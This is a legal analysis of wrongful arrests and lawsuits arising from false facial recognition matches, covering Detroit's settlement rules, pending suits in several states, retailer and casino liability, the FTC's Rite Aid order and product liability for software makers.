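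An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Police hold 100 lineups, and the suspect is guilty in 50 of them. Witnesses pick a guilty suspect 80 percent of the time. They pick an innocent suspect 10 percent of the time if he looks no more like the culprit than the others in the lineup do, but 60 percent if he is a lookalike.

| Invented example | Guilty suspects picked | Innocent suspects picked | Chance that a picked suspect is guilty |
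|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent suspects are not lookalikes | 40 | 5 | 89% |
| Innocent suspects are lookalikes | 40 | 30 | 57% |

A witness's pick multiplies the odds that the suspect is guilty by the rate at which witnesses pick guilty suspects, divided by the rate at which they pick innocent ones. That ratio is 80 ÷ 10, or eight, in the first row. In the second row it is 80 ÷ 60, or about 1.3, so the pick barely raises the chance of guilt above the 50 percent that the police started with.

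Detroit's usual method of assembling lineups made the problem worse. The ACLU quoted a report that Margaret Kovera, an expert on eyewitness evidence, wrote for Williams's lawyers. She noted that the software had chosen Williams's photograph from millions, while the detective had taken the other five from a collection of saved pictures. She wrote that Williams very probably looked more like the thief than any of the other five did. The ACLU also cited an analysis of several studies, which found that witnesses were more likely to pick an innocent suspect when the others in the lineup resembled him only moderately.

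There are some good replies to this argument. A witness who met the culprit may remember things that a still photograph does not show. The victim in Woodruff's case had spent hours with the suspect, though the ACLU pointed out that he had been drinking and believed she had drugged him. Police have long put people in lineups because they resembled a sketch or a description, and courts did not treat every such identification as worthless. A search of millions of photographs should find much closer lookalikes than a sketch does, but the difference is one of degree.

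Another difficulty is that probable cause is a low standard, and a court might well accept a 57 percent chance of guilt. But that figure depends on the assumption that half the leads were correct to begin with. If only one lead in five is correct, a pick in the second row raises the chance to just 25 percent. The argument therefore depends largely on how often the software and the examiner together find the right person. Detroit's police say they have no data on how often face searches have led to an arrest or a conviction.

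The ACLU argues that police should not hold a lineup until they have evidence besides the face search. It cites the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, which recommends that officers have a substantial basis for believing a suspect is guilty before showing the suspect to a witness. Detroit's police chief, James White, came close to agreeing in August 2023, when he acknowledged that going straight from a face search to a lineup could taint the lineup, because the person from the search might be the one who looked most like the suspect.

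Levy discussed the ACLU's argument for several pages and seemed sympathetic to it. She noted that nobody knew whether the real suspect's photograph was in the database. But at a hearing in April 2025, Woodruff's side had said on the record that it was not adopting the argument. Courts normally decide only the points the parties raise, and an outside organisation that files a brief cannot add new ones. After the ruling, Land complained that investigators had relied too heavily on face recognition, which is close to the point his side had declined to make in court.

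### The rules Detroit accepted

The Williams settlement resolves the question that Levy left open, but only for Detroit's police. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) contains the settlement's terms and the new police directives, several of which correspond to mistakes in the three cases.

| What happened | What the rules now require |
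|---|---|
| Police ran a search to find a shop thief (Williams). | Searches only for robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion |
| Someone who had not seen the theft viewed the lineup (Williams). | Only a witness who saw the suspect in person may view a lineup. |
| A lineup followed directly from the search (all three). | A supervisor must first confirm that there is independent, reliable evidence against the suspect. |
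| The match and the witness's pick were the only evidence (all three). | Police need further independent evidence before they make an arrest or request a warrant. |
| The photograph was eight years old (Woodruff). | Photographs must date from around the time of the crime. |
| The lead detective was present at the lineup (Woodruff). | An officer who does not know which person is the suspect must run the lineup. |

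First-degree home invasion means breaking into a home while armed or while somebody else is lawfully there. Detroit had already limited face recognition to serious crimes before the settlement. The city used the technology for nearly two years before the Board of Police Commissioners approved its first policy in 2019, which included that limit and said that a match could not be the sole basis for an arrest. The rule on arrests did not protect Woodruff in 2023, because the police could also cite the lineup.

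Detroit began to tighten its rules before the settlement. A few days after Woodruff sued, White announced that officers could no longer put images from a face search into a lineup and that two captains would have to review warrant requests in cases involving a face search. He blamed the arrest on police work rather than the software and gave no sign that the department would use the software less, according to Cwiek (2023).

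A ban on using images from the search in lineups would not have prevented Woodruff's arrest, because her lineup photograph was a different mugshot from the one the software had found. More reviewers might not have prevented it either. The settlement requires two examiners and a supervisor to approve each lead, but three people had already approved the lead in her case. The requirement for independent evidence would have prevented the arrest. The directive's examples of such evidence include DNA, phone location data and a timeline of the suspect's movements, and it states that a lineup combined with a match is not enough.

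The rules also require police to disclose more about the quality of a match. The report on each lead must include the probe image, both as police received it and after any editing, and must list anything that could make the result less reliable, such as poor lighting or a partly covered face. It must also give the date of the candidate's photograph and the number of other pictures of that person in the database. These details could expose a weak match, because a result is suspicious if the software matches an old photograph but not several newer ones of the same person. The report must also include a warning that any match is false if the culprit's photograph is not in the database.

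Officers must attach this report to any warrant request that names the person, and give it to the prosecutor if charges follow. According to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), the settlement also requires police and prosecutors to tell defence lawyers about the search. But the county prosecutor was not a party to the suit, so it is unclear how far the agreement binds that office.

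An officer who breaks the face recognition rules can lose their job. The city cannot weaken the new protections for four years, and the court can enforce the agreement until 28 June 2028. But only the parties to the agreement can ask the court to enforce it. If Detroit police wrongly arrest someone else, that person will have to bring a new lawsuit, although a clear breach of the rules could help show that the officer acted recklessly.

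In *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*, the ACLU described the resulting policy as the strongest of any police department in the country. The Detroit Police Department made a similar claim for its policy in *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025), a presentation to the commissioners.

### Have the police kept to the rules?

The settlement gave the police 180 days to audit their earlier cases. Auditors had to go through a log of searches that began on 22 February 2017 and identify every arrest or warrant up to 10 August 2023 that followed a lead. For each one, they had to establish whether police had held a lineup and whether any independent evidence supported the arrest. If they found no such evidence, the department had to notify the prosecutor, but not the person it had arrested.

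Nobody outside the department seems to know what the audit found. In the spring of 2026, a police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that the audit was complete but could not immediately provide a summary. This is a serious gap, since the audit could show whether there were more cases like the three that became public and might give some idea of how often the leads were right.

The Detroit Police Department reported 102 face recognition searches in 2023 and 27 in 2024, though it told BridgeDetroit the 2024 figure was 28. Its *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) lists nine searches in 2025, up to 28 December. Those nine produced one lead, compared with 40 possible matches in 2023. All nine images were of Black men, as were 92 of the 102 in 2023, so any weakness in how the software handles Black faces would affect nearly every search.

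The police attribute the drop to the new rules. Ramis Wadood, one of the ACLU's lawyers, also sees it as a sign that the rules are working, though he thinks the number should be zero. The timing suggests that the settlement is not the whole explanation, because searches had already fallen by almost three quarters in 2024, and the department did not put the settlement's policy changes into effect until August of that year. White's restrictions after the Woodruff suit may have contributed.

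The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) reports no searches in violation of policy in 2025, or in 2026 up to 5 April. These are the department's own figures, and they count only improper searches. They do not show whether officers followed the rule that would have protected Woodruff, which requires independent evidence before a lineup or an arrest. But there was only one lead in 2025, so officers had few opportunities to break that rule.

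BridgeDetroit's spring 2026 report named no suit against the city later than Woodruff's. Wadood said similar problems were appearing elsewhere in Michigan, where other police forces can use the state police's face search system without being bound by Detroit's rules.

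## How have courts outside Detroit treated arrests that began with a face match?

Outside Detroit, no court seems to have decided yet, on a full record of evidence, whether police could lawfully arrest someone after a false match. Most of the suits have settled or are at an early stage. They differ mainly in what evidence the police had besides the match.

### A match and nothing else

In November 2026 S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, considered an arrest that allegedly rested on face recognition alone. After someone tried to cash a fraudulent cheque, Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the city of Florence, concluded from a face match that the person was Alain Vizcay Osorio. Osorio went to jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank at the time. He sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

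Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. According to ID Tech, he wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found good reason to believe that Kilmer would not have got a warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. The second point may help other plaintiffs more than the first, because it fits the old rule on misleading affidavits. If a court corrects the affidavit and only a software match remains, there is very little evidence to support the warrant.

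Kilmer denied wrongdoing and claimed qualified immunity, arguing that Osorio had not shown a breach of clearly established law. Meredith rejected the immunity claim for now. In Woodruff's case, Judge Levy had thought the detective would probably have had immunity because there was no precedent. The two judges may disagree less than it appears, because the Detroit detective had a victim's identification as well as the match, while Kilmer allegedly had only the match. An officer hardly needs a precedent about software to know that an arrest requires some reliable evidence against the person.

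Meredith decided a question of law on assumed facts, so the ruling does not establish that Kilmer actually relied on the match alone. Discovery might show that he also compared the bank's footage with a photograph of Osorio, or spoke to the cashier. Kilmer may be able to appeal, and he can raise immunity again after discovery. The decision does not bind other judges, and courts deciding whether a right was clearly established rely mainly on decisions from appeals courts and the Supreme Court.

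Osorio alleges that Florence police policy allows face recognition to be used only for leads, not to establish a suspect's identity. That is useful evidence of what Kilmer should have known. Breaking a department's rule does not in itself violate the Constitution, but an officer who knew the rule will find it harder to describe the arrest as an honest mistake. The same policy would make it harder to blame the city.

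### An officer's look at the same pictures

If Kilmer did compare the photographs himself, the court would have to decide how much his comparison adds. It probably adds little, because the officer has the same images as the software and already knows which match it returned. Dillon's *First Amended Complaint* cites an average error rate of about 30 percent for professional facial examiners on simulated face recognition tasks, and a detective usually has less training than those examiners.

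Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks in February 2019 after a false face match and what Dillon's lawyers call a tainted visual confirmation by an officer. Parks had been miles from the crime and had an alibi that police could have checked. He spent ten days in jail and had sued for malicious prosecution by the end of 2020. His suit could have tested how courts treat such arrests, but it seems to have settled before any ruling on the evidence. The ACLU counted three settled suits in December 2024. Two were presumably Williams's and Oliver's, and the third was most likely Parks's, since his suit had been running long enough to get through discovery.

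Randal Quran Reid had never been to Louisiana when police in Georgia arrested him on a Louisiana warrant in November 2022. Dillon's lawyers say that some visual identification followed the face recognition search in every case they list, including Reid's. Reid also sued for malicious prosecution, in federal court in Louisiana. That claim suits this kind of arrest because the officers who detained him were acting on another state's warrant, and the alleged fault lay with those who had obtained it. There is no known ruling in his case on whether there was probable cause.

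Angela Lipps's suit is still going and may answer the question that Parks's left open. In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army ID to take thousands of dollars from banks in the Fargo area of North Dakota, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran a face search that led to a social media photo of Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. West Fargo's police chief later said the software had identified a potential suspect "with similar features" to Lipps, and that his department had passed this on as intelligence. A Fargo detective then compared the surveillance video with her social media accounts and driving-licence photo, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026).

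Officers arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025. She stayed in a Tennessee jail until October and then in a North Dakota one, because she could not pay a $100,000 bond. Prosecutors dropped the charges on Christmas Eve, after she and her lawyer produced bank records showing she had been in Tennessee during the thefts. By then she had spent nearly six months in jail and lost her home and car, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

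In September 2026 Lipps sued the city of Fargo and Detective Lucas Heck, who had asked for the warrant, for $10 million. She alleges that she differed from the woman in the video in build, facial features and tattoos, and that Heck did not investigate properly before seeking the warrant. She also alleges that the city failed to train and supervise officers who used face recognition.

According to Lipps, the search used the photograph on the fake identity card. If so, the lead was weaker still, because a fraudster's card may not show her own face. Even a correct match to the photograph might identify someone who had never been near the bank.

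Fargo's police initially denied any wrongdoing. Their chief, Dave Zibolski, said the warrant was based on probable cause, a prosecutor had reviewed the case, a judge had approved the extradition and detectives had taken steps beyond the match, according to *Fargo Police Defend AI-Linked Probe After Woman’s Wrongful Jailing*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. At a press conference in March 2026, he acknowledged "investigative errors" and said the face recognition tool should not have been used. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reported that he apologised to the community but not to Lipps, citing the continuing investigation. He has since left the department.

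The city now denies all of Lipps's allegations and wants the court to dismiss the case with prejudice, which would prevent her from bringing the same claims again, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). The denial does not necessarily contradict the chief's admission, because negligence alone would not win her the case.

The approvals Zibolski cited are weaker safeguards than they sound. A prosecutor who sees an incomplete account of the evidence cannot correct it. An extradition hearing also offers little protection, because the Supreme Court held in *Michigan v. Doran* (1978) that courts in the state of arrest may not reconsider probable cause once a judge in the other state has found it and the governor has granted extradition.

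Lipps also has a legal advantage that Woodruff lacked. North Dakota is under the Eighth Circuit appeals court, which decided *Kuehl v. Burtis*, the case about an officer who ignored evidence of innocence. *Kuehl* did not help Woodruff because the detective had not known she was pregnant. But if Heck had seen photographs of Lipps that showed a different build and different tattoos, Lipps can argue that he ignored that evidence. Heck would probably reply that people's weight changes and that photographs can hide tattoos. The warrant also still gives him some protection.

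The length of her detention is a separate dispute. Six Fargo detectives received an email about the arrest in July, nearly five months before the department says it knew, according to Kramer in *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error*. This could support her claim that Fargo was responsible for the months she spent in jail. But the Tennessee authorities were also dealing with alleged probation violations from an unrelated case before they sent her north, so the city can argue that the face match was not the reason for all of her time in jail.

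### When a witness agrees with the software

Robert Dillon, like Williams, says that the police relied on a witness who had not seen the crime. On the night of 2 November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The police had only poor pictures of him, taken by photographing a screen playing the security footage. Scott O'Connell, the lead investigator, compared them with booking photographs and the sex offender registry and found no match. Weeks later he asked other agencies for help, and one ran a face search, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026).

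James Walters, a sergeant in the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, allegedly made the search in FACES, a system run by the Pinellas County sheriff that held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. Dillon, a crab fisherman in Fort Myers, came up as "a 93% match", a similarity score, not a probability. A witness then picked him from a set of photographs.

Police arrested Dillon in August 2024 and held him overnight. He pledged the title to his truck to get out on bail. Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks, but it took him almost a year to clear his record. In June 2026 he sued with the ACLU's help, asking for damages and changes in police policy.

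Dillon's strongest argument is that O'Connell's warrant application omitted evidence in Dillon's favor. A McDonald's manager had told police that the man was a regular customer, according to Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search*. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and had told police he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. O'Connell had also searched automatic number-plate reader records, which showed no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the area within 48 hours of the incident. Dillon alleges that O'Connell knew all of this when he swore the affidavit and that the magistrate learned none of it.

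Distance matters because a statewide search can return people from anywhere in the state. Suppose, using invented figures, that only 10 percent of a restaurant's regular customers live outside its area, but 95 percent of the people in the database do. A distant address is then 9.5 times as likely for a false match as for a true one, so it would lower a lead's chance of being right from 50 percent to under 10 percent. If the witness's pick multiplies the odds by only 1.3, as in the earlier example of a lookalike in a lineup, the chance rises to about 12 percent. This is why a magistrate would want to know that the suspect was a regular.

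The evidence for Dillon has some gaps. Number-plate readers record only the cars that pass them, and he could have travelled in someone else's car. His lawyers describe the witness as someone "who did not see the underlying crime", but the witness could still have known the man's face from earlier visits. If so, the witness's choice would carry more weight than one made from security footage alone.

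The Jacksonville Beach police and the Jacksonville sheriff's office told ABC News (*Man sues law enforcement*, 2026) that they could not comment. The Pinellas sheriff's office called the claim that it had failed to train officers "patently false", said that search results "are never 'matches'", and argued that liability rested solely with any officer who made an arrest because someone's photograph had appeared in a search. The ACLU of Florida's original complaint (*Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint*, 2026) named the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant, but the amended complaint of July 2026 does not.

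In both Dillon's and Lipps's cases, one police force made the search and another used the result, which makes it harder to establish who is responsible. Zibolski said his department "would not have allowed" the software that West Fargo had bought. Fargo can use this to deny that its own policy caused the arrest, but Lipps can answer that officers who receive results from a neighbouring force still need training in how to handle them. Jacksonville Beach had a written rule that results were only leads, but it covered only FACES. Dillon's lawyers say the rule gave no guidance on what other evidence officers needed, how to put together a lineup after a search, or what to tell a magistrate.

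Dillon's lawyers argue that the Jacksonville authorities knew of the danger, citing arrests in Detroit, New Jersey, Maryland and Georgia that the press had reported before O'Connell applied for his warrant. Courts usually expect a pattern of violations by the defendant's own staff, so mistakes in other states may not be enough. The lawyers' local example is Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville detectives arrested in 2015 over a $50 drug sale after a search that gave a low confidence score. Two more Jacksonville cases became public in 2026, after Dillon's arrest, so they are weaker evidence of what officials knew before it.

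### What the rulings have in common

The table includes the three Detroit cases and runs roughly from the least additional evidence to the most.

| Case | Evidence besides the match | Stage reached | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osorio (Kentucky) | Allegedly none | Judge refused to dismiss, November 2026 | Pending |
| Parks (New Jersey) | An officer's visual comparison | Apparently settled after discovery | No known ruling on the merits |
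| Reid (Louisiana) | A visual identification, according to Dillon's lawyers | Suit in federal court | No known ruling on the merits |
| Lipps (North Dakota) | A detective's comparison with her photographs | City denied the claims and asked for dismissal | Pending |
| Williams (Detroit) | Pick by someone who had seen only the video | Settled before judgment | $300,000 and new police rules |
| Dillon (Florida) | Pick by someone who had not seen the crime | Amended complaint, July 2026 | Pending |
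| Oliver (Detroit) | A witness's pick | Settled; motion for summary judgment withdrawn | $110,000 |
| Woodruff (Detroit) | Pick by the victim, who had met the suspect | Summary judgment, August 2025 | Detective won |

Only Woodruff's case produced a decision on the merits. Together with Meredith's early ruling, it suggests that police cannot arrest someone on a match alone but usually can if a victim who met the culprit also picks that person. Neither judge had to decide whether police can make an arrest when an officer has compared the pictures or a witness has seen only a recording. Courts may decide that in Lipps's and Dillon's cases, but perhaps not the same way, because the five suits outside Detroit went to courts in five different federal circuits, and an appeals court's ruling binds only the courts in its own circuit.

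Settlements may also make these claims look weaker than they are. A city that expects to lose has good reason to pay before a judge rules, so the cases that reach a decision may tend to be those the police can win. Woodruff's case is an imperfect example, because her lawyer said Detroit had offered to settle with her too.

### How many wrongful arrests have there been?

The best current count is from July 2026, when the ACLU and the other lawyers representing Dillon counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests after a false match. In April, the ACLU had counted at least 14. In more than half of the 15 cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a set of photographs.

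That total is already out of date. In September, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) described the wrongful arrest of a 38-year-old man by Jacksonville sheriff's officers, which brings the count to at least 16. Osorio would make it 17, unless the ACLU had already included him. His suit was on file by July, but he is not among the examples in Dillon's complaint. The total also depends on whether it includes arrests that began with a casino's own match, like the one in Reno.

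The true number is probably higher, partly because these cases take a long time to become public. For 12 of the arrests, Dillon's lawyers give the dates of the arrest and the first public report. The median gap is between nine and ten months, but some are far longer. St. Louis police arrested Christopher Gatlin in August 2021, and his case became public in January 2025. Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman, was arrested in June 2021 at the request of Maryland police, and her case did not become public until April 2026. If recent cases follow the same pattern, many of the wrongful arrests made in 2026 are not yet public.

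A person can be arrested and charged without learning that a face search led the police to them. If wrongly accused, they may blame a mistaken witness and never suspect the software. In June 2026 New Jersey's Supreme Court required the state to disclose any use of face recognition in its investigation, according to *Face Surveillance & Biometrics*, a page from the American privacy group EPIC. Even a defendant who suspects a false match may be unable to prove it. Lynch maintained that the Jacksonville search had produced one, but he could not get enough information before his trial to challenge the result.

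## Who is liable when a store or casino supplies the false match?

Shops and casinos also use face recognition, usually to spot people they have barred or suspect of theft, and some pass the results to the police. If a false match leads police to arrest an innocent customer, the customer can sue the officer on the usual legal grounds but needs different grounds to sue the business.

### Why the Constitution rarely reaches a business

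Section 1983 covers only people who act "under color of" state law. A business that reports a suspected crime normally acts as a private party, even if an arrest follows. Courts make exceptions when a business and the police work very closely. In *Smith v. Brookshire Brothers* (1975), the Fifth Circuit appeals court allowed a Section 1983 claim against a supermarket because local police would arrest anyone the store named as a shoplifter, without doing their own investigation. In *Tsao v. Desert Palace* (2012), the Ninth Circuit, which covers Nevada, held that a Las Vegas casino guard acted under color of law when he used authority from the local police to issue a gambler a criminal citation. She still lost her federal claim against the casino because she could not show that the casino's own policy caused the violation.

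Most plaintiffs therefore rely on state law, which offers several possible claims.

| Claim against the business | What the plaintiff must usually show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| False imprisonment | The business held the person without legal authority, or got the police to do so. | Naming a suspect is not enough if the police made their own decision. |
| Malicious prosecution | The business caused a prosecution maliciously and without probable cause. | Its staff may have honestly believed the match. |
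| Defamation | The business falsely told someone that the person was an offender. | Reports to police are usually privileged unless malicious. |
| Negligence | The business carelessly caused the harm. | Many courts recognise no duty of care towards the person a crime report names. |

In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Rodriguez* (2002), the Texas Supreme Court explained that a business that reports a crime and names a suspect is not liable for false imprisonment unless it asked for or directed the arrest, or knowingly gave the police false information. Without this rule, people might be afraid to call the police. That concern justifies protecting a frightened witness who makes a mistake, but it is a weaker reason to protect a company that has installed a system for naming suspects, because the company can test the system, train its staff and insure itself against mistakes.

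A customer has a better claim if the business's own guards detained them. Most states let shopkeepers briefly hold someone they reasonably suspect of theft, so the dispute may be about whether a face recognition alert is reasonable grounds for suspicion. In NIST's example of a casino with 500 people on its watchlist and 10,000 visitors a day, the software produces about five false alarms daily. If it also correctly flags one listed person a day, five of every six alerts are wrong, but if it correctly flags 20, four in five are right. A casino therefore can't tell how reliable an alert is unless it records how earlier alerts turned out.

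### The Reno casino arrest

On 17 September 2023 Jason Killinger, a long-haul driver for UPS, visited the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, during a break. The casino's software matched him to a man it had barred months earlier for sleeping on the premises. The *Complaint*, by Killinger's lawyer, Keyser-Cooper, calls that man M.E. Security guards stopped Killinger and called the police. The casino was open to anyone it had not barred, so the accusation of trespassing depended entirely on Killinger being M.E.

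The officer, Richard Jager, said on his body camera that the software gave "a 100% match" and that the two men were "strikingly similar", according to Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability over Mistake AI Based Casino*. Killinger says he offered several forms of identification, a UPS pay stub and his vehicle registration. Jager took the conflicting names as a sign that one man was using two identities. Killinger says he was also accused of getting a fake licence from a friend at the motor vehicle agency. Under that reasoning, genuine documents could not help him, but his fingerprints eventually cleared him.

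Killinger sued the casino separately, and it settled for an undisclosed sum, so no court decided whether the casino could hold him because of an alert, or whether it worked closely enough with the police to be liable under Section 1983. If police routinely accepted a casino's matches without checking them, the arrangement would resemble the one in *Smith*.

Killinger's July 2025 suit named only Jager. In March 2026 Judge Miranda Du ruled that Jager had qualified immunity for the arrest itself. Killinger's claims that Jager used excessive force, prosecuted him maliciously and fabricated evidence are continuing. The fabrication claim may be the most promising if Killinger can prove it, since qualified immunity rarely protects an officer who lied.

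Du also let Killinger add the city as a defendant. Jager apologised in his testimony and acknowledged that he had received no training on face recognition, according to This Is Reno (2026). The city's police began such training in September 2025, two years after the arrest. The federal rules of evidence generally bar Killinger from using that change to prove the city was at fault, so that defendants aren't discouraged from making improvements.

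Biometric Update reported that Jager, then a rookie, said he had made as many as hundreds of similar arrests, and that the suit alleges thousands across the department. These figures suggest a habit but do not show how many of the arrests were unlawful. Many of those arrested may really have been on a casino's list, and officers may have confirmed their names first. Killinger's lawyers will need the arrest records to show that officers regularly treated an alert as sufficient evidence.

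In September, Burt reported that the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, were supporting Killinger (*Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*, 2026). By mid-October, the city's liability depended on training, according to Burt's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (2026). No final ruling against the city was known as of December.

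Jager's immunity may help the city, even though the city has no immunity of its own. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits have held that poor training cannot amount to deliberate indifference to a right that courts have not clearly established, though those rulings do not bind a court in Nevada. Killinger could also avoid the problem by arguing that the city had a custom of treating a business's match as an identification. He would then be challenging that custom rather than the city's training.

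### Harvey Murphy and the Houston robbery

In January 2022 two armed men robbed a Sunglass Hut shop in Houston. Harvey Murphy's lawyer, Daniel Dutko, told FOX 26 Houston (*Man suing Macy's, Sunglass Hut for $10 million following false arrest*) that Sunglass Hut may not have had face recognition software. Dutko said Sunglass Hut took its video to the department store chain Macy's, which identified the robber as Murphy and said he had robbed Macy's before. According to the trade publication Retail Customer Experience, a Macy's representative told police that Murphy had robbed two stores. If the software was wrong, one false match may have made Murphy a suspect in two robberies.

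Murphy, who was 61 when he sued, was living in California at the time of the robbery. His lawyers say he was in a Sacramento jail that day on unrelated charges. Police nevertheless arrested him in October 2023, Fortune (2024) reported. *Macy's Hit With $10M Lawsuit After Faulty AI Facial Recognition Software Leads* (El-Yaouti, 2024) reports that he spent ten days in jail, where he says he was sexually assaulted. Prosecutors dropped all the charges.

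On 18 January 2024 Murphy sued Macy's and EssilorLuxottica, the parent company of Sunglass Hut, for false imprisonment and negligence, according to Bend Bulletin's *Macy's faces lawsuit for alleged false arrest due to facial recognition tech* (2024). He also sued three individuals and asked a state court in Houston for $10 million.

Under *Rodriguez*, the companies can argue that they only named a suspect and the police decided to arrest him. Murphy would have a stronger claim if he could show that their staff pressed for his arrest, or told police the identification was certain despite knowing it was not. He could also argue that the companies did more than report a crime, because they conducted part of the investigation themselves. But a Texas court might decide they owed him no duty of care. He would also have to show that violence in jail was a foreseeable result of naming the wrong man.

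No ruling or settlement in Murphy's case was known as of December 2026, and the public account of the search comes largely from his side. Androvett's *Man Sues Sunglass Hut, Macy's over False Imprisonment, Sexual Assault*, a press release announcing the suit, blames "faulty AI", but a poor image or the person who reviewed the result could equally be at fault. Which software Macy's used is also unclear. ABA Journal's *Macy's uses facial recognition software to identify customers on security cameras* reports that an earlier Illinois suit over consent alleged the chain used Clearview's, but no known evidence connects Clearview to Murphy's arrest.

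### The Rite Aid order

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a business even if no one has been arrested. In December 2023 it announced a settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The software compared shoppers with a list of people staff suspected of theft or other misconduct, and sent alerts to employees' phones. Employees then followed shoppers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police.

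The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches. In one five-day period, it generated more than 900 alerts for one person's picture at over 130 stores from New York to Los Angeles. Nobody could have made all those visits, so a simple check of times and places would have caught most of the errors. In another case, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match.

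*Fortune* attributed the false accusations largely to low-quality images. The FTC's complaint also blamed the way Rite Aid ran the system, alleging that the company had not tested the software's accuracy before using it, had not properly tracked false alerts, and had trained its staff poorly. False matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas than in mostly white ones. The stores with face recognition were also disproportionately in areas where white people were not the largest group, so shoppers there faced more searches and more errors per search.

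The FTC could act against Rite Aid without proving that it had imprisoned or defamed anyone, because the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Shoppers could not easily avoid Rite Aid's system because the company did not tell them about it. This test suits face recognition better than false imprisonment law does, because it applies to a whole system and lets the FTC count many small humiliations together. But individuals cannot sue under the Act, so a shopper who wants compensation must use state law.

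The order banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance in its stores for five years. The company also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. If it later used another automated biometric system, it would have to test the system, tell the people on its list and investigate their complaints. The order included no fine and no payments to shoppers. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier. The company settled, so no court tested the FTC's evidence or legal theory.

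The ban soon lost most of its practical effect because Rite Aid, already bankrupt when it settled, went bankrupt again in May 2025 and closed its last stores that October. The order does not bind other retailers, but it shows what the FTC then considered reasonable care. A plaintiff suing another retailer could cite it as evidence that the risks were well known.

### Why software makers are rarely held liable

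Wrongly arrested people seldom sue the company that made the software. Dillon originally sued three police bodies and two officers, but no software company, according to ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026). Lipps sued only the city of Fargo and its detective.

A software maker's best defence is usually its warning that a result is only a lead. If a detective ignores the warning, the maker can say that it disclosed the danger and that the detective's decision caused the arrest. The maker also has little control over what an officer writes to a judge. In the Ohio case in which the ACLU filed its brief, the detective had received such a warning but left face recognition out of his affidavit, according to NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026).

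Plaintiffs also have difficulty proving that the software malfunctioned. If the culprit is not in the database, a system without a minimum similarity score will return the innocent people who most resemble the culprit, as designed. The plaintiff therefore has to argue that the design was unreasonable, and may need access to trade secrets to do so.

According to the FTC, one of Rite Aid's face recognition suppliers disclaimed any warranty of accuracy in its contract. That term could stop Rite Aid from suing the supplier, but it should not by itself defeat a shopper's claim, because the shopper never agreed to it.

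Consumer law can apply to developers that exaggerate what their software does. In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, an American developer, of claiming without adequate evidence that its face recognition software had no racial or gender bias. The company had also said it trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it used images of only about 100,000 people. The settlement prohibits misleading claims about accuracy and bias. Because the case concerned advertising, the FTC did not have to show that anyone had been wrongly accused.

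### The case for product liability

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries that defective products cause, even to people who never bought them. In many states, a design is defective if it creates a foreseeable risk that a reasonable alternative would have reduced. A face recognition company could require a minimum similarity score, reject very poor images, or stop displaying scores in a form that officers mistake for probabilities. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, says that a warning does not excuse a manufacturer from adopting a safer design when one is reasonably available. Makers can now foresee that some officers will ignore warnings, because the press has reported several arrests in which officers did so.

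Makers can answer that a minimum score would also hide some of the culprits the police are looking for, and that police are professional customers who can decide how much risk to accept. This is a fairly good defence of long candidate lists in serious cases, but a much weaker defence of showing a percentage that looks like the chance of a correct match, since removing the percentage would do almost no harm. If the Peppermill's software did display "a 100% match", a product liability claim could focus on that display.

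No American court is known to have decided such a claim over a false face match. The closest precedent for claims against makers of face recognition tools is *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), in which a mother sued the foundation behind a tool that estimated whether defendants were safe to release before trial. A court had used the tool before releasing a man who allegedly killed her son. The Third Circuit held that the tool was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because it supplied information and recommendations to judges. A face search also gives officials information to base a decision on, but face recognition companies sell their tools, whereas the foundation did not distribute its tool commercially.

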